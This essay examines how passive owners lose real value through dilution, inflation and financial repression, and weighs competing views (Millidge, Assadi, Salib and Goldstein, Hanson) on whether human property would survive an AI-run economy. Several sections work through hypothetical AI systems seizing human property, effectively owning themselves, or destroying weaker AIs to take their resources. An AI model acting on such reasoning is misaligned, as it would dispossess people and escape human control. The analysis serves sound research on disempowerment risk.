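# How passive owners lose value without seizure: share dilution, inflation and financial repression, and what they imply for human property in an AI-run economy

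## How an owner can lose value and keep title

Legal title is the recognised right to an asset, recorded for example in a deed, a bank's books or a share register. Real value is how much the asset can buy. A government that seizes a farm takes both from the owner, but an owner can also lose real value while keeping title. A bank balance that never falls may buy half as much after twenty years. An investor may keep the same hundred shares but own a smaller fraction of the company after it issues thousands more to other people.

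Seizure, or confiscation, means openly taking an asset or cancelling the title to it. Erosion means that the owner loses real value, or a share of the economy, but keeps the title. Passive owners, who live off assets they neither manage nor have the power to defend, are the most exposed to erosion. They include depositors, pensioners and people who save through index funds, which buy a slice of every company on a published list such as the S&P 500. A founder with a controlling stake can block a share issue that would cost her money, but someone who owns a ten-millionth of the same company through a fund will probably never hear of it.

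### Units, value per unit and the price level

Take a household with $100,000 in a bank deposit and $200,000 in an index fund. For either asset,

**real value = (units held × money value per unit) ÷ price level**

The price level is an index of what goods and services cost, equal to 1 in the starting year, and inflation is the rate at which it rises.

The deposit is counted in dollars, so its real value depends only on the number of dollars, which grows with interest, and the price level. If the bank pays 2% a year while prices rise by 6%, the deposit's real value is multiplied each year by 1.02/1.06, or about 0.962, a loss of 3.8%. Economists usually work with a simpler figure, the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Here it is minus 4%, close to the exact figure. After ten years the balance is about $121,900, but it buys only what $68,100 bought at the start.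 The deposit has lost nearly a third of its real value, even though its balance rose every year.

Inflation reduces the real value of a deposit only when it exceeds the interest rate. Had the bank paid 8%, the depositor would have come out ahead. Interest can fall short because savers accept a fixed rate and prices then rise faster than anyone expected. It can also fall short because of financial repression, meaning government rules that hold interest rates below what a free market would pay and steer savings into government debt. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2014) describes the usual methods. Governments cap rates directly, as the United States did with Regulation Q, which barred banks from paying interest on current accounts and limited what they could pay on savings. Governments also create what the paper calls a captive audience for their bonds, for instance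 by making pension funds hold them or by banning private dealings in gold. Under such rules, savers can lose value even when inflation is moderate and expected. Real interest rates in the advanced economies were negative in about half the years from 1945 to 1980.

Reinhart and Sbrancia also count forgone interest as a loss. Suppose a saver earns 1% above inflation where an open market would have paid 3%. The deposit's real value rises every year, but the saver has still paid a tax of two percentage points, which the government keeps as lower interest on its debt. The identity cannot show this loss because it includes only what the household has, not what it would have had under other rules.

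Capital controls are legal limits on moving money across borders or into other currencies. They stop the household from exchanging its units for better ones, such as a deposit in a steadier currency or shares in a foreign company, though they need not change any term of the identity. They matter because they give the other channels time to work. A real interest rate of minus 4% does little harm to savers who can leave in the first month, but those who must stay for ten years lose a great deal.

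The household's index fund can lose value through a fall in value per unit. One share in a company is worth the value of the whole company divided by the number of shares. Dilution is a fall in an owner's fraction of the company because the company issues new shares to others. The household holds as many units as before, but the company's value is divided among more shares. Whether this makes the household poorer depends on what the company receives for the new shares. The household loses nothing if the company sells them at full price, because the cash offsets the increase in shares, but it loses value if the company gives them away.

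### Purchasing power and share of the economy

The identity measures what an owner can buy. Comparing the owner's holdings with everyone else's requires the owner's share of the economy, which is the owner's wealth or income divided by the total. This share falls whenever the total grows faster than the owner's part, so an owner can become richer every year while their share shrinks.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. The deposit behaves as above, the index fund gains 7% a year after inflation, and the economy's total wealth grows by 15% a year after inflation, far faster than in any rich country today. After ten years, the household's position is as follows.

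| | At the start | After ten years, in starting prices | Purchasing power | Share of total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | $100,000 | $68,000 | down 32% | down 83% |
| Index fund | $200,000 | $393,000 | up 97% | down 51% |
| Household | $300,000 | $461,000 | up 54% | down 62% |

This household has become 50% richer, but its share of the economy has fallen by more than half.

One possible reason an index fund falls so far behind the market it is supposed to follow is displacement, a fall in existing shareholders' fraction of all corporate profits as new companies owned by others take a growing part. An index fund holds only the companies in its index, so it misses new firms that have not sold shares to the public. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects most of the growth in a period of rapid economic change to go to such firms.

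*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment for humanity as a whole. In relative disempowerment, people keep a great deal of wealth and purchasing power while AI systems command a growing share of the economy's resources and make more of its decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. The first can lead to the second because land, energy and raw materials are limited, and buyers whose share of all spending keeps shrinking may be outbid for them even while other goods become very cheap. A price index that averages cheap entertainment with expensive land can stay flat while the cost of staying alive rises.

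Arguments about AI and property often confuse losing a share of total wealth with losing purchasing power. The main historical example in Beren's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* is Europe's landowning aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power and lost its dominance within one or two centuries. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay objects that the nobility's heirs are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. The essay and the commenter may both be right, because the essay is about the aristocracy's share of wealth and power, while the objection is about what the heirs can buy. Another reply notes that today's titled British families are a small remnant of the old landowning class. An average over the families that kept their money leaves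 out those that lost it, so it cannot show how the whole class fared, even in purchasing power.

### What counts as expropriation

Many people would call a large enough loss of this kind expropriation, even if the owner keeps title. Lawyers have argued for about a century over whether it is, mostly in disputes between foreign investors and host states. *Expropriation* (2012), a report by the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, sets out the accepted categories. Direct expropriation is an open and deliberate compulsory transfer of title or physical seizure. Indirect expropriation is a total or near-total deprivation without a transfer of title or physical seizure. In the Starrett Housing case, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal recognised that a state can make property rights so useless that they must be treated as expropriated, even though the state does not claim to have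 expropriated them and the owner formally keeps title. Ordinary regulation in the public interest is a separate category, which may hurt an owner just as badly but normally brings no compensation.

The border between the last two categories is still unsettled. The OECD's *The Future of Investment Treaties* (2026) reports on an October 2025 meeting open to delegates from 101 jurisdictions. The delegates worked on a draft under which a measure must substantially deprive the investor of the basic attributes of property, including the right to use, enjoy and dispose of it. They ran out of time before reaching the clause on ordinary regulation.

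The household's deposit would almost certainly fail such a test, because the household could withdraw and spend every dollar throughout the ten years in which the deposit lost a third of its value. The treaties also protect foreign investors, and this household saved at home. Yet Reinhart and Sbrancia treat this kind of loss as a tax on savers. Writers on AI are no more consistent in how they use the word "expropriation". Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* is mainly concerned with violent and total expropriation, while Filan's (2026) interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, has a separate heading for "non-total expropriation". Because the word's meaning varies so much, it is more useful to ask three questions about any particular loss.

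Sometimes what an owner loses goes to someone else. When a rule holds interest below inflation, the borrower, often the government, repays in money that buys less and gains what the saver loses. When a company issues cheap shares, the recipients gain at the expense of existing holders. But if a firm in the owner's index fund fails because nobody wants its product, much of its value disappears. According to UNCTAD, lawyers still debate how much a direct economic benefit to the state should count in deciding whether an indirect expropriation has occurred.

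*Did someone decide it?* A legislature or ministry sets an interest ceiling, and a company's directors or shareholders approve a share issue. Displacement can happen without any such decision, through the choices of thousands of founders and customers who never considered the household. In an intermediate case, a finance ministry may keep a ceiling in place while inflation climbs past it, without ever saying that its purpose was to cut its debt at savers' expense.

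Whether the owner could have avoided the loss depends mostly on capital controls and the rules on what pension funds must hold. A depositor who could have moved their money but didn't has a weaker complaint than one whom the law prevented from moving it. Avoiding displacement instead requires the chance to buy into young private companies, which most index-fund investors do not have.

For a seized farm, the answers are yes, yes and no. They are the same for a savings account under an interest ceiling in a country that closes off the alternatives, even though the saver's title is sound. Displacement is harder to classify. Somebody gained, but an investor whose fund has doubled has lost only part of their share of a larger total, and there may be no one to blame.

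### Why AI raises the matter

Most adults now live mainly from work, not from assets they own passively. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received close to 60% of American national output for more than a century. If AI systems came to do most productive work, that income would shrink, and people would live from assets, pensions and government transfers, as retirees do now. Money would probably still matter. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do the full range of human mental work) argues that prices will exist as long as many separate actors trade, since prices carry information the actors need. In that case, the real value of people's savings would still depend on the number of units they hold, the value of each unit and the price level.

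Retirees today, however, live in countries that need the rest of the population. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has done much to make governments responsive, perhaps more than elections have. They give the example of states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to people they do not tax. That example is better evidence about citizens' influence than about their standard of living. Still, an economy run by AI would put nearly everyone in the retiree's position, with no working generation whose cooperation the state needed. Dwarkesh argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that humanity's whole stake would then depend on whether the present system of laws, contracts and property rights survived.

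There are three competing views of what would happen to human property in an AI-run economy. Beren argues that people would keep their claims and might grow much richer, while their share of the economy fell towards zero. Assadi argues that human property would stay secure because AI systems that owned property themselves would fear being the next to lose it. A sceptical reader commenting on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that powerful AI systems that disliked the results of the existing property system would abolish it or rebuild it without human owners.

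## The view that human claims will shrink without being taken

Beren Millidge's essay on capital ownership makes assumptions that favour human owners: AI develops slowly enough for the economy to adjust, there is no war or revolution, and humans own all the capital at the outset. Even so, Millidge doubts that a competitive economy would by default turn humanity into a class of rentiers, living on rent, dividends and interest while machines did the work, as many people infer. Millidge thinks this outcome is possible, and perhaps the best one from a purely human point of view. The essay gives five reasons for doubt, none of which involves anyone seizing property.

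### Why owners would not keep all the gains

New technology changes what counts as capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland, whose yield was well known and stable. Factories and railways were riskier but could earn far more, so industrialists who began with modest sums overtook landowners. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, perhaps in computing power or AI systems. People who own most of today's capital would have to exchange it for assets they barely understand, and switching would cost them money.

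Millidge argues that passive owners cannot in practice protect themselves by buying a slice of everything, though an aristocrat who had mortgaged his estate and bought into every new industry would have done well. Index funds miss most new firms, and although a pension fund can reach some of them through venture capital funds, each middleman takes a cut. Many of the best young firms also need little outside money, so outsiders never get the chance to buy much of them. An early factory owner could start with a small loan and pay for the second factory out of the profits of the first, and founders of successful websites have done much the same.

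Even where humans supply the money, they would not receive all the value it creates. A landlord who charges everyone the same rent leaves some of that value with every tenant who would have paid more. To capture it, owners would have to act as a single monopolist and charge each customer the most they would pay, a practice economists call perfect price discrimination. Millidge thinks feudal landlords came close, since tenants had no alternative to land and everyone knew roughly what a field would yield.

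Factories let tenants keep more of the value they got from land. Suppose a riverside plot is worth £50 a year to a farmer and £1,000 to a mill owner. A landlord who competes with other landlords might let it for £60, leaving the mill owner £940 to invest in a second mill. Even a cartel of landlords would have missed part of the gain, because only the mill owner knew what a mill could earn. Millidge argues that independent AI agents would build up their own capital in the same way, by using human-owned capital more profitably than its owners could foresee.

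Managers also know more about a company than its shareholders, and an index investor has almost no reason to study any one company. As a result, shareholders can usually prevent only the worst abuses. Because AI managers would work faster and coordinate better than humans, Millidge expects people to lose practical control long before they lose ownership.

In *Active Controllers or Wealthy Rentiers?*, Acheson, Campbell and Turner (2015) studied the ownership records of public companies in Victorian Britain and found that many large shareholders had limited voting rights and no family member on the board. They describe these shareholders as wealthy gentlemen capitalists. Apparently an investor could have very little say in a company and still be rich, so losing control need not mean losing value, at least where managers are human and courts work.

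### The arithmetic of a small leak

Millidge's remaining reason is that fast growth shrinks old stakes. Some value always "leaks" from the original owners to new entrants, and the new entrants then invest it. If 1% leaks in each round of investment, the original owners hold 99% after one round and 99% of 99% after two. In general,

**original owners' share after n rounds = 0.99ⁿ**

If existing owners lost 1% of their share in each round, they would have about half of it left after 69 rounds and 37% after 100. Millidge considers 1% far too optimistic and guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the value in a real economy. At a 50% loss per round, their share would fall below 1% in seven rounds. Faster growth would also make each round shorter.

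The formula is harsher than it looks, because it applies the leak to everything the owners have. That suits an upheaval in which old capital becomes worthless and has to be replaced. In a calmer transition, owners would keep their existing wealth and lose only part of the growth. Suppose they reinvest everything but lose a fraction L of the growth on their capital, while new entrants keep all the growth on theirs. The original owners' wealth then grows at (1 − L) times the economy's rate. Once the whole economy is G times its original size,

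**original owners' share = G^(−L)**

and their wealth has been multiplied by G^(1−L). The results depend heavily on the size of the leak.

| Leak from new growth | Share after 100-fold growth | Owners' wealth | Share after million-fold growth | Owners' wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.5% | 95 times larger | 87% | 870,000 times larger |
| 10% | 63% | 63 times larger | 25% | 250,000 times larger |
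| 50% | 10% | 10 times larger | 0.1% | 1,000 times larger |

In this version, a 1% leak hardly matters, even over a million-fold expansion. Millidge's conclusion therefore holds only if the leak is large or the economy keeps replacing its capital. Millidge gives reasons to expect both but does not measure them.

Neither formula allows for spending, which would speed up the decline. People have to spend money to live, while an AI system might reinvest everything it earned. If human owners spent 2% of their wealth each year and AI owners spent nothing, human wealth would halve relative to AI wealth in about 34 years, even if both earned the same return and human owners lost nothing in other ways.

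### Whether AI systems can own what leaks

The formulas describe a division between old owners and new ones. Humanity as a whole loses its share only if the new owners are AI systems that can hold wealth, reinvest it and keep the proceeds, which is the most important assumption in the argument. In the Industrial Revolution, the share that old owners lost went to other people. If the law still did not recognise AI property, most of the lost share would presumably go to founders and managers. A pensioner with an index fund would lose just as much, but humans would still own everything.

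One reader of the essay on LessWrong objected that Millidge assumes AI systems would have the leverage to change the law. But they might not need to change it. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems could effectively own themselves. An AI system that ran a company whose human owners never intervened could accumulate and reinvest wealth without any legal right to it.

Another reader argued that humans would keep most of the capital if AI systems reliably served their owners. If aristocrats had held 80% of the capital in 1760, and 80% of all industrialists and workers had devoted themselves to enriching them, there would have been little reason for their share to fall. They would have had loyal managers and known as much as their rivals.

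Millidge's remedy depends on much the same condition. He recommends preventing populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and leaving long-term planning to humans. He thinks businesses have little reason to build such independent agents, since obedient ones are more useful. A commenter disagreed, because an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who cannot. The commenter is probably right about demand for such agents, but a company can want an agent that plans years ahead and still keep everything the agent earns. Whether value passes to AI systems depends less on how far ahead they plan than on who controls their earnings.

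### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is the decline of the landed aristocracy. Britain is the fairest test, because Millidge's argument assumes peace and the British aristocracy declined without a revolution. But that decline came late, and competition from new industry explains only part of it.

The landed class did very well during the Industrial Revolution. *Unequal English Wealth since 1670* (Lindert, 1986) estimates the wealth of the living from probate records, which give the value of estates at death. Between 1740 and 1875, people of landed title and merchants (defined to include industrialists and financiers) both grew richer relative to the rest of society. Excluding land and buildings, the average wealth of the richest 1% rose from 32 times that of the bottom 95% to 106 times.

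Land and buildings fell from about 61% of household assets in the late seventeenth century to about 42% in 1875. The titled class thus grew richer in other assets as its traditional asset became less important, although merchants gained even faster. This is some evidence against the claim that old owners cannot move into new forms of capital.

Businessmen overtook the greatest landowners in wealth only around the First World War. *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich* (Scott, 2021) reconstructs a tax office list of everyone who declared an income above £50,000 in 1928–29, equivalent to a fortune of roughly £1 million. Landowners made up 9.4% of those Scott could classify. The richest aristocrats, the Dukes of Bedford and Westminster, ranked seventh and eighth, with incomes of £360,000 and £336,000. The shipping magnate John Ellerman, whose father had left £600, received £1,553,000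 that year.

Some of the causes Scott gives fit Millidge's account. Cheap imported food had cut landed incomes since the 1880s, and land values fell steeply after 1914. Many families sold only after most of the damage to land values had been done. The very richest had begun buying other assets in the nineteenth century and mostly stayed near the top, while the gentry and minor aristocrats fared worst. Running a firm also paid, since three-quarters of the people Scott identified took an active part in business.

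But Scott attributes the clustering of these business fortunes mainly to cartels, mergers and barriers to entry, which let owners keep gains that would otherwise have gone to new competitors. If human shareholders owned similarly protected businesses in an AI economy, they might keep far more of the gains than Millidge expects.

Economists have also considered whether the aristocrats' own attitudes caused their decline. Doepke and Zilibotti (2005), in *Social Class and the Spirit of Capitalism*, note that standard theories of inequality cannot explain why the richest and best-educated people did not benefit most from industrialisation. Their explanation, developed in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2008), is that families adapt their children's attitudes to how the family earns its living. Middle-class parents, whose work took skill and experience, taught patience and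 hard work, while parents who lived on rents taught a refined taste for leisure. If this is right, today's passive owners could avoid the aristocrats' mistake by saving more, but they might have to compete with AI systems that have no taste for leisure.

The twentieth-century evidence does not favour aristocratic habits as the explanation. Bond and Morton (2022), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, collected all the available probate records of hereditary peers. Peers' average wealth did not fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, even relative to the rest of society, and serious decline began only with the Second World War. Writing in The Conversation, they put the average estate at over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century and about £5 million later. The families of businessmen with new peerages, who had gained from industrialisation,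 started out much richer than the old landed families but lost that lead over time. Bond and Morton mainly blame the political and fiscal climate after the war.

Later work on the same records sorts peers by the year they inherited and dates the turning point to 1922, shortly after Parliament raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 20% to 40%. The rate eventually reached 80%. Probate values leave out money in family trusts and gifts made during life, so some of the apparent decline is tax avoidance. But the share of the country's wealth owned by the richest 1% of Britons also fell, from about 70% around 1900 to less than 20% in the early 1980s.

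British aristocrats survived more than a century of industrial competition with their wealth largely intact, then lost much of it during the world wars and heavy taxation that came later. Millidge could answer that industrial growth gave other classes the money and organisation to take power, which led to the taxes. That is plausible, but it changes the argument, because the speed of the decline would then depend on who governs and what they choose to tax, and those can't be predicted from a leak rate.

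### Losing control through due process

A second essay on LessWrong describes how owners could lose their property legally. It assumes that humans keep control of AI and that the value of capital soars, but argues that ordinary investors would probably still lose their stakes. Its analogy is an alternative French Revolution in which a few nobles make the kingdom's laws so complicated, and its finances so full of loopholes, that the other nobles lose their position through due process rather than having their property taken by force.

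According to the essay, ordinary people have been able to profit from shares because capital tends to gain value, because they know enough to make sensible decisions, and because they can defend what they own. AI would strengthen the tendency of capital to gain value. Investors could still make sensible decisions without outwitting hedge funds, since buying and holding a broad index takes almost no information. But defending a stake requires reliable information, and AI makes convincing lies easy to produce. A shareholder who cannot find out what a company has done cannot sue over it, or check whether anyone else is suing on their behalf.

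The essay offers two examples. A company in which OpenAI's main shareholders had invested might buy out OpenAI's other shareholders at a surprisingly low price. Or Google might hire its most important investors and pay them large salaries in place of dividends, so that money once shared among all shareholders would go to a few. The author acknowledges that laws protecting minority shareholders already cover such schemes, but worries that the companies with the best AI would find cleverer ones.

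The winners would be other people with better AI and better lawyers, so these losses could occur even if AI systems owned nothing. The losers could become poorer in absolute terms, whereas the owners in Millidge's account might be growing richer. The legal version is therefore more alarming for someone living on an index fund.

This view also has less evidence behind it, since its examples are hypothetical. Small shareholders have some protection because large institutions hold the same shares on the same terms and can afford to fight. Cheap AI could also help small owners by reading every filing and flagging every suspicious deal, provided they could trust it. The advice that accompanies this view is still to invest, but not to rely on shares in the very long run.

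### Growing richer with a smaller share

Millidge's conclusion is milder than the essay's title suggests. People who owned substantial capital and invested it well would probably see high returns, and almost everyone might live far better than today, even as humanity's share of the economy fell towards zero. Millidge's analogy is the aristocracy, whose descendants have modern medicine and easy travel, and Millidge suspects that a minor rich person today is better off than a powerful lord several hundred years ago. Millidge also expects human political power to outlast human economic power, so governments could redistribute some of the surplus to people who owned little. All this might take many decades or even centuries.

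This is a much weaker claim than a prediction of expropriation. Someone who predicts expropriation has to explain who would take human property and why nobody would stop them. Millidge has to assume only a steady loss by human owners, new owners who reinvest, and enough time. Humans would mainly lose influence over the future. A family whose wealth had grown a thousandfold while the economy grew a millionfold would have little reason to complain about its standard of living, but such families would no longer decide what the economy produced.

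Individual owners would also have little reason to resist. One commenter on Millidge's essay pointed out that aristocrats never had a common plan. Many gained from industry, and some became industrialists. An investor who backs a profitable AI-run firm may likewise double her money while helping to shrink humanity's share. Trying to keep any wealth from leaking to AI systems is also dangerous. Millidge warns that if human owners took the whole surplus of independent AI systems, those systems would have a clear motive to unite against them.

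The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on growth. In a separate LessWrong exchange about property in the very distant future, one participant argued that shares in most of today's companies might eventually be worth too little to keep their owners alive. The participant reasoned that the companies could keep issuing shares to others over astronomical lengths of time, that the reachable universe is finite, and that the firms that mattered might not accept outside investors. Another participant replied that there might be better index funds by then, and that QQQ, a fund that tracks large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, is already pretty good.

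A better fund would help only if those firms sold shares to the public, which the first participant doubted. The argument about a finite universe is also sound, because once growth stops, any further fall in the owners' share reduces their wealth. If they lost 1% of their share each round, they would have half as much after 69 rounds. They could run short of necessities sooner if land and energy became expensive while the economy was still growing.

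## The view that human property will stay secure

Guive Assadi, like Millidge, expects AI systems to end up owning most of the world's property. He asks whether they would then take the rest by force, and thinks they would have good reason not to, provided they had built up their own property under the same laws as everyone else.

Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI developers simulated tasks for training their models. He proposes that the law let advanced AI systems earn wages, make contracts and own land, shares and bonds. He would limit these rights to systems whose goals stay much the same across situations. People would no longer own such systems, but they could still own land, chip makers and other companies, and live off the returns without working.

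The proposal would cost some human owners money from the start. Shareholders in an AI developer have a claim on whatever its models earn, which they would lose if the models kept their wages. Assadi told Filan in an interview for the podcast AXRP that developers could train AIs to hand over their wages willingly, or that the law could give the developer a stake of less than 100% in each system. Under the second arrangement, people would give up part of their property to make the rest safer.

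### Alaska and the fear of being next

Private and state property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win the war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they don't seize Alaska's property mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People who might lose their property tomorrow have little reason to work or invest today, so even the winners would find less to buy. They would also gain little, since Alaska's wealth split among the other 340 million or so Americans would come to a one-time gain of about $3,000 each.

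That last point supports Assadi's view more strongly in an AI economy. If people held 0.1% of all wealth and the economy grew by 15% a year, AIs that seized everything people owned would gain about as much as they would from two and a half days of ordinary growth.

Filan objected that Alaskans work, fight back and closely resemble the people who would rob them. Humans in Assadi's future would produce nothing, so AIs could agree to rob only the unproductive, and every AI that still had a job would feel safe.

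Assadi replied with an imagined economy of humans and three kinds of AI, called A, B and C in order of ability. The A systems still do useful work, so a rule against owners who do no useful work would not harm them now. But once newer systems overtake them, they will have savings and no useful work, as humans already do, and the rule they helped establish will apply to them. The B systems can expect the same later, and the C systems face the same risk from AIs not yet built. Even an AI that felt sure of its own future might depend on workers and customers who did not. On this reasoning, human owners would be safe even if AIs did not care about them, had no use for their labour and could easily defeat them.

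The reasoning depends on AIs caring about their property after they stop working. Some would, such as the machine in a standard AI-risk example that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could keep buying paperclips with its savings long after its labour became worthless. But Filan and Assadi agreed that a company building an AI worker would, other things being equal, prefer one with no wish to retire. If most AI workers wanted nothing beyond their current task, they would have no reason to defend obsolete workers' savings.

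AIs that did care would still have to choose the existing property system over some alternative. Assadi calls secure property a focal point, a rule that people follow because they expect everyone else to follow it. AIs could instead settle on a rule that recognised only the property of AIs, or only that of agents with a superhuman ability to coordinate. Assadi doubts that they would cooperate so perfectly, because they could still hide information from one another and break promises. He also points out that very unequal parties already share one legal system. For example, Amazon does not take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is far better organised than he is.

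His argument fails if a single AI suddenly becomes so capable that it needs nobody else. There would then be no other agents to alarm and no economy worth preserving. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without new chips, at 5–10%.

### What war communism can prove

Assadi's main historical evidence is war communism, the policy the Bolsheviks adopted in 1918. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and suppressed private trade. In the interview, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin abandoned the policy in 1921.

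These figures describe a country that was also fighting a civil war and had just left a world war. Assadi acknowledges both wars but does not separate the damage they did from the damage done by confiscation. He also gives no starting year. If the falls are measured from 1913, they include three years of world war before the Bolsheviks took power.

War communism is good evidence that robbing producers is ruinous, because a peasant who expected officials to take the harvest could plant less the following spring. A pensioner who loses a portfolio of shares has no output to cut. War communism therefore supports Assadi's conclusion about idle owners only if producers see the idle owners' fate as a warning.

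Filan offered a reason to doubt that they would. People kill pigs without worrying that they are setting an example for more powerful AIs. Assadi answered that most people have never considered the possibility, and that animals do not respect any rule against killing. But Filan's impression is that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk, who have considered it. A distant precedent seems to have little influence on people when following it would mean giving something up now.

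### AIs that never become obsolete

The argument also depends on AIs expecting to fall behind. Filan suggested that some might not. Engineers can record how they trained an AI and inspect its workings, and they could design it from the start to be easy to upgrade. An AI that expected to stay useful indefinitely could take property from those who are no longer useful without fearing that the same would later happen to it.

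Assadi replied that if AIs can improve indefinitely, perhaps people can too, for example as digital copies of human brains. Filan thought this would be harder, since nobody designed the brain to be upgraded. Even if it is possible, it would protect pensioners only if it happened before their property was taken.

Assadi's better answer was that the strongest AIs would still need the others. Filan imagined permanently useful AIs doing 60% of the work, weaker AIs doing 40% and humans doing none. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages because their own savings no longer looked safe. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on their computers, whereas human conquerors can't use captured land to copy themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. He added that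 an economy will probably always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, so the strongest AIs would have to replace the ones they destroyed.

But the replacements would have no savings. The strongest AIs could keep what the old models had owned and build new ones that cared only about the job. For Assadi's answer to work, the weaker AIs must be both useful and hard to replace.

Filan also worried that once one AI had succeeded in seizing property, the others would have less reason to hold back. Even if seizure were irrational for every AI, each might have a 0.5% chance of trying it. If those chances were independent, a group of 139 AIs would be more likely than not to include at least one that tried. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police one another, since they would all suffer if the property system broke down.

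Even by Assadi's estimate, the protection is incomplete. He put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. These figures are guesses, and they don't cover a fall in the value of assets such as pensions.

### Safety through trade or shared law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose similar rights for a different reason. They think AIs would stay peaceful because they would want to keep trading with people.

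Their model begins with humans and AIs each deciding whether to attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off at peace. Enforceable contracts add another option, a small exchange worth 3 to each side that they can repeat indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Both sides might still attack, because neither wants to be peaceful alone, but both now have a reason to avoid that outcome.

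The calculation gives distant exchanges the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more exchanges. That holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. The expected total is the same if each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but trade protects people only while AIs expect it to continue for a long time.

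Salib and Goldstein think human property might stay secure even if AIs become better than people at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because the half-hour is worth $500 to her. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power for more valuable work. But if the AI was short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the power supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that once people have nothing to offer, AIs would again do best by seizing what people own.

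This theory is more reassuring for workers than for passive owners. People could also trade land and other resources with AIs, but Salib and Goldstein note that this trade would last only until the AIs had acquired those resources. A pensioner would benefit mainly because a peace kept to preserve trade with human workers would cover pensioners too.

A commenter on a LessWrong post also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply mentioned cost disease, the tendency of slow-growing industries to take a larger share of spending as everything else becomes cheaper. Services that only people could provide might therefore become a large part of the economy. Most of the benefit would again go to people who sold their labour.

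Assadi's version, like an older argument by the economist Robin Hanson, does not require AIs to want anything from people. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares living among robots with moving to another country. People choosing where to work would want neighbours who valued their skills, while people choosing where to retire would care less about that and more about low prices and safety from theft. Neither group would pay much attention to surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people could retire in comfort among far more capable robots, as long as the robots used the same law among themselves as they did with people. His essay *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with strangers.

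Hanson's condition about shared law resembles Assadi's fear of being next, since robots would hesitate to weaken a law they relied on themselves. But a law that applies to everyone can still cost some people much more than others. A sensible retiree would ask about inflation and taxes as well as burglary, and could move away if they rose, but humanity as a whole could not.

### A loss of 2% a year

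Assadi's argument is about total expropriation, and he thinks smaller takings are sometimes rational. His example is Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans. Jefferson wanted them to replace hunting and older kinds of farming with modern agriculture. They would then need much less land, perhaps a tenth as much by Assadi's estimate, and the United States could acquire the rest. Assadi described this to Filan as a semi-coerced sale, in which tribes would receive ploughs or training and keep recognised borders around their remaining land. He called the policy economically rational, without claiming that it was just.

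Assadi thinks Andrew Jackson's later policy was irrational even on its own terms. Jackson broke the government's agreements with the Cherokees and removed them from their land, which taught tribes further west not to trust American promises. On his account, fear of setting a bad precedent was a reason to honour the agreements, but not to leave the tribes with most of their land. The example also suggests that taking some of a group's property may lead to more being taken. White settlers kept invading the land promised to the Cherokees, and Jackson gave up trying to protect it.

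A slower loss would test the argument further. Suppose a government, run by people or AIs, holds interest rates two percentage points below inflation, so every passive owner loses 2% of their wealth each year. Retired AIs lose at the same rate as people. After a century, each owner has lost 87% of their wealth without losing title to anything.

Fear of being next would count against such a policy but might not stop it. Suppose the policy brings a working AI $2 a year and will cost it $2 a year forever once it retires. If the AI discounts future money at 5% a year and expects to work for another 20 years, its gains are worth about $25 today and its losses about $15, so it should support the policy. It would oppose the policy if it expected to retire within about 14 years. For a more patient AI with a discount rate of 2%, the break-even point is about 35 years, and an AI that did not discount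 the future at all would always oppose the policy.

The same arithmetic could favour seizure. An AI that took $100 now and was certain to lose $100 in 20 years would come out ahead, because at a 5% discount rate the later loss is worth only about $38 today. Seizure is dangerous because no AI could be certain that the loss would wait 20 years, and because work and investment might collapse in the meantime. A steady loss of 2% a year reduces both risks, since every AI can work out what it will lose. An investment that would have returned 7% after inflation still returns 5%, so most owners would keep investing, and weaker AIs would be more likely to ask for slightly higher wages than to strike.

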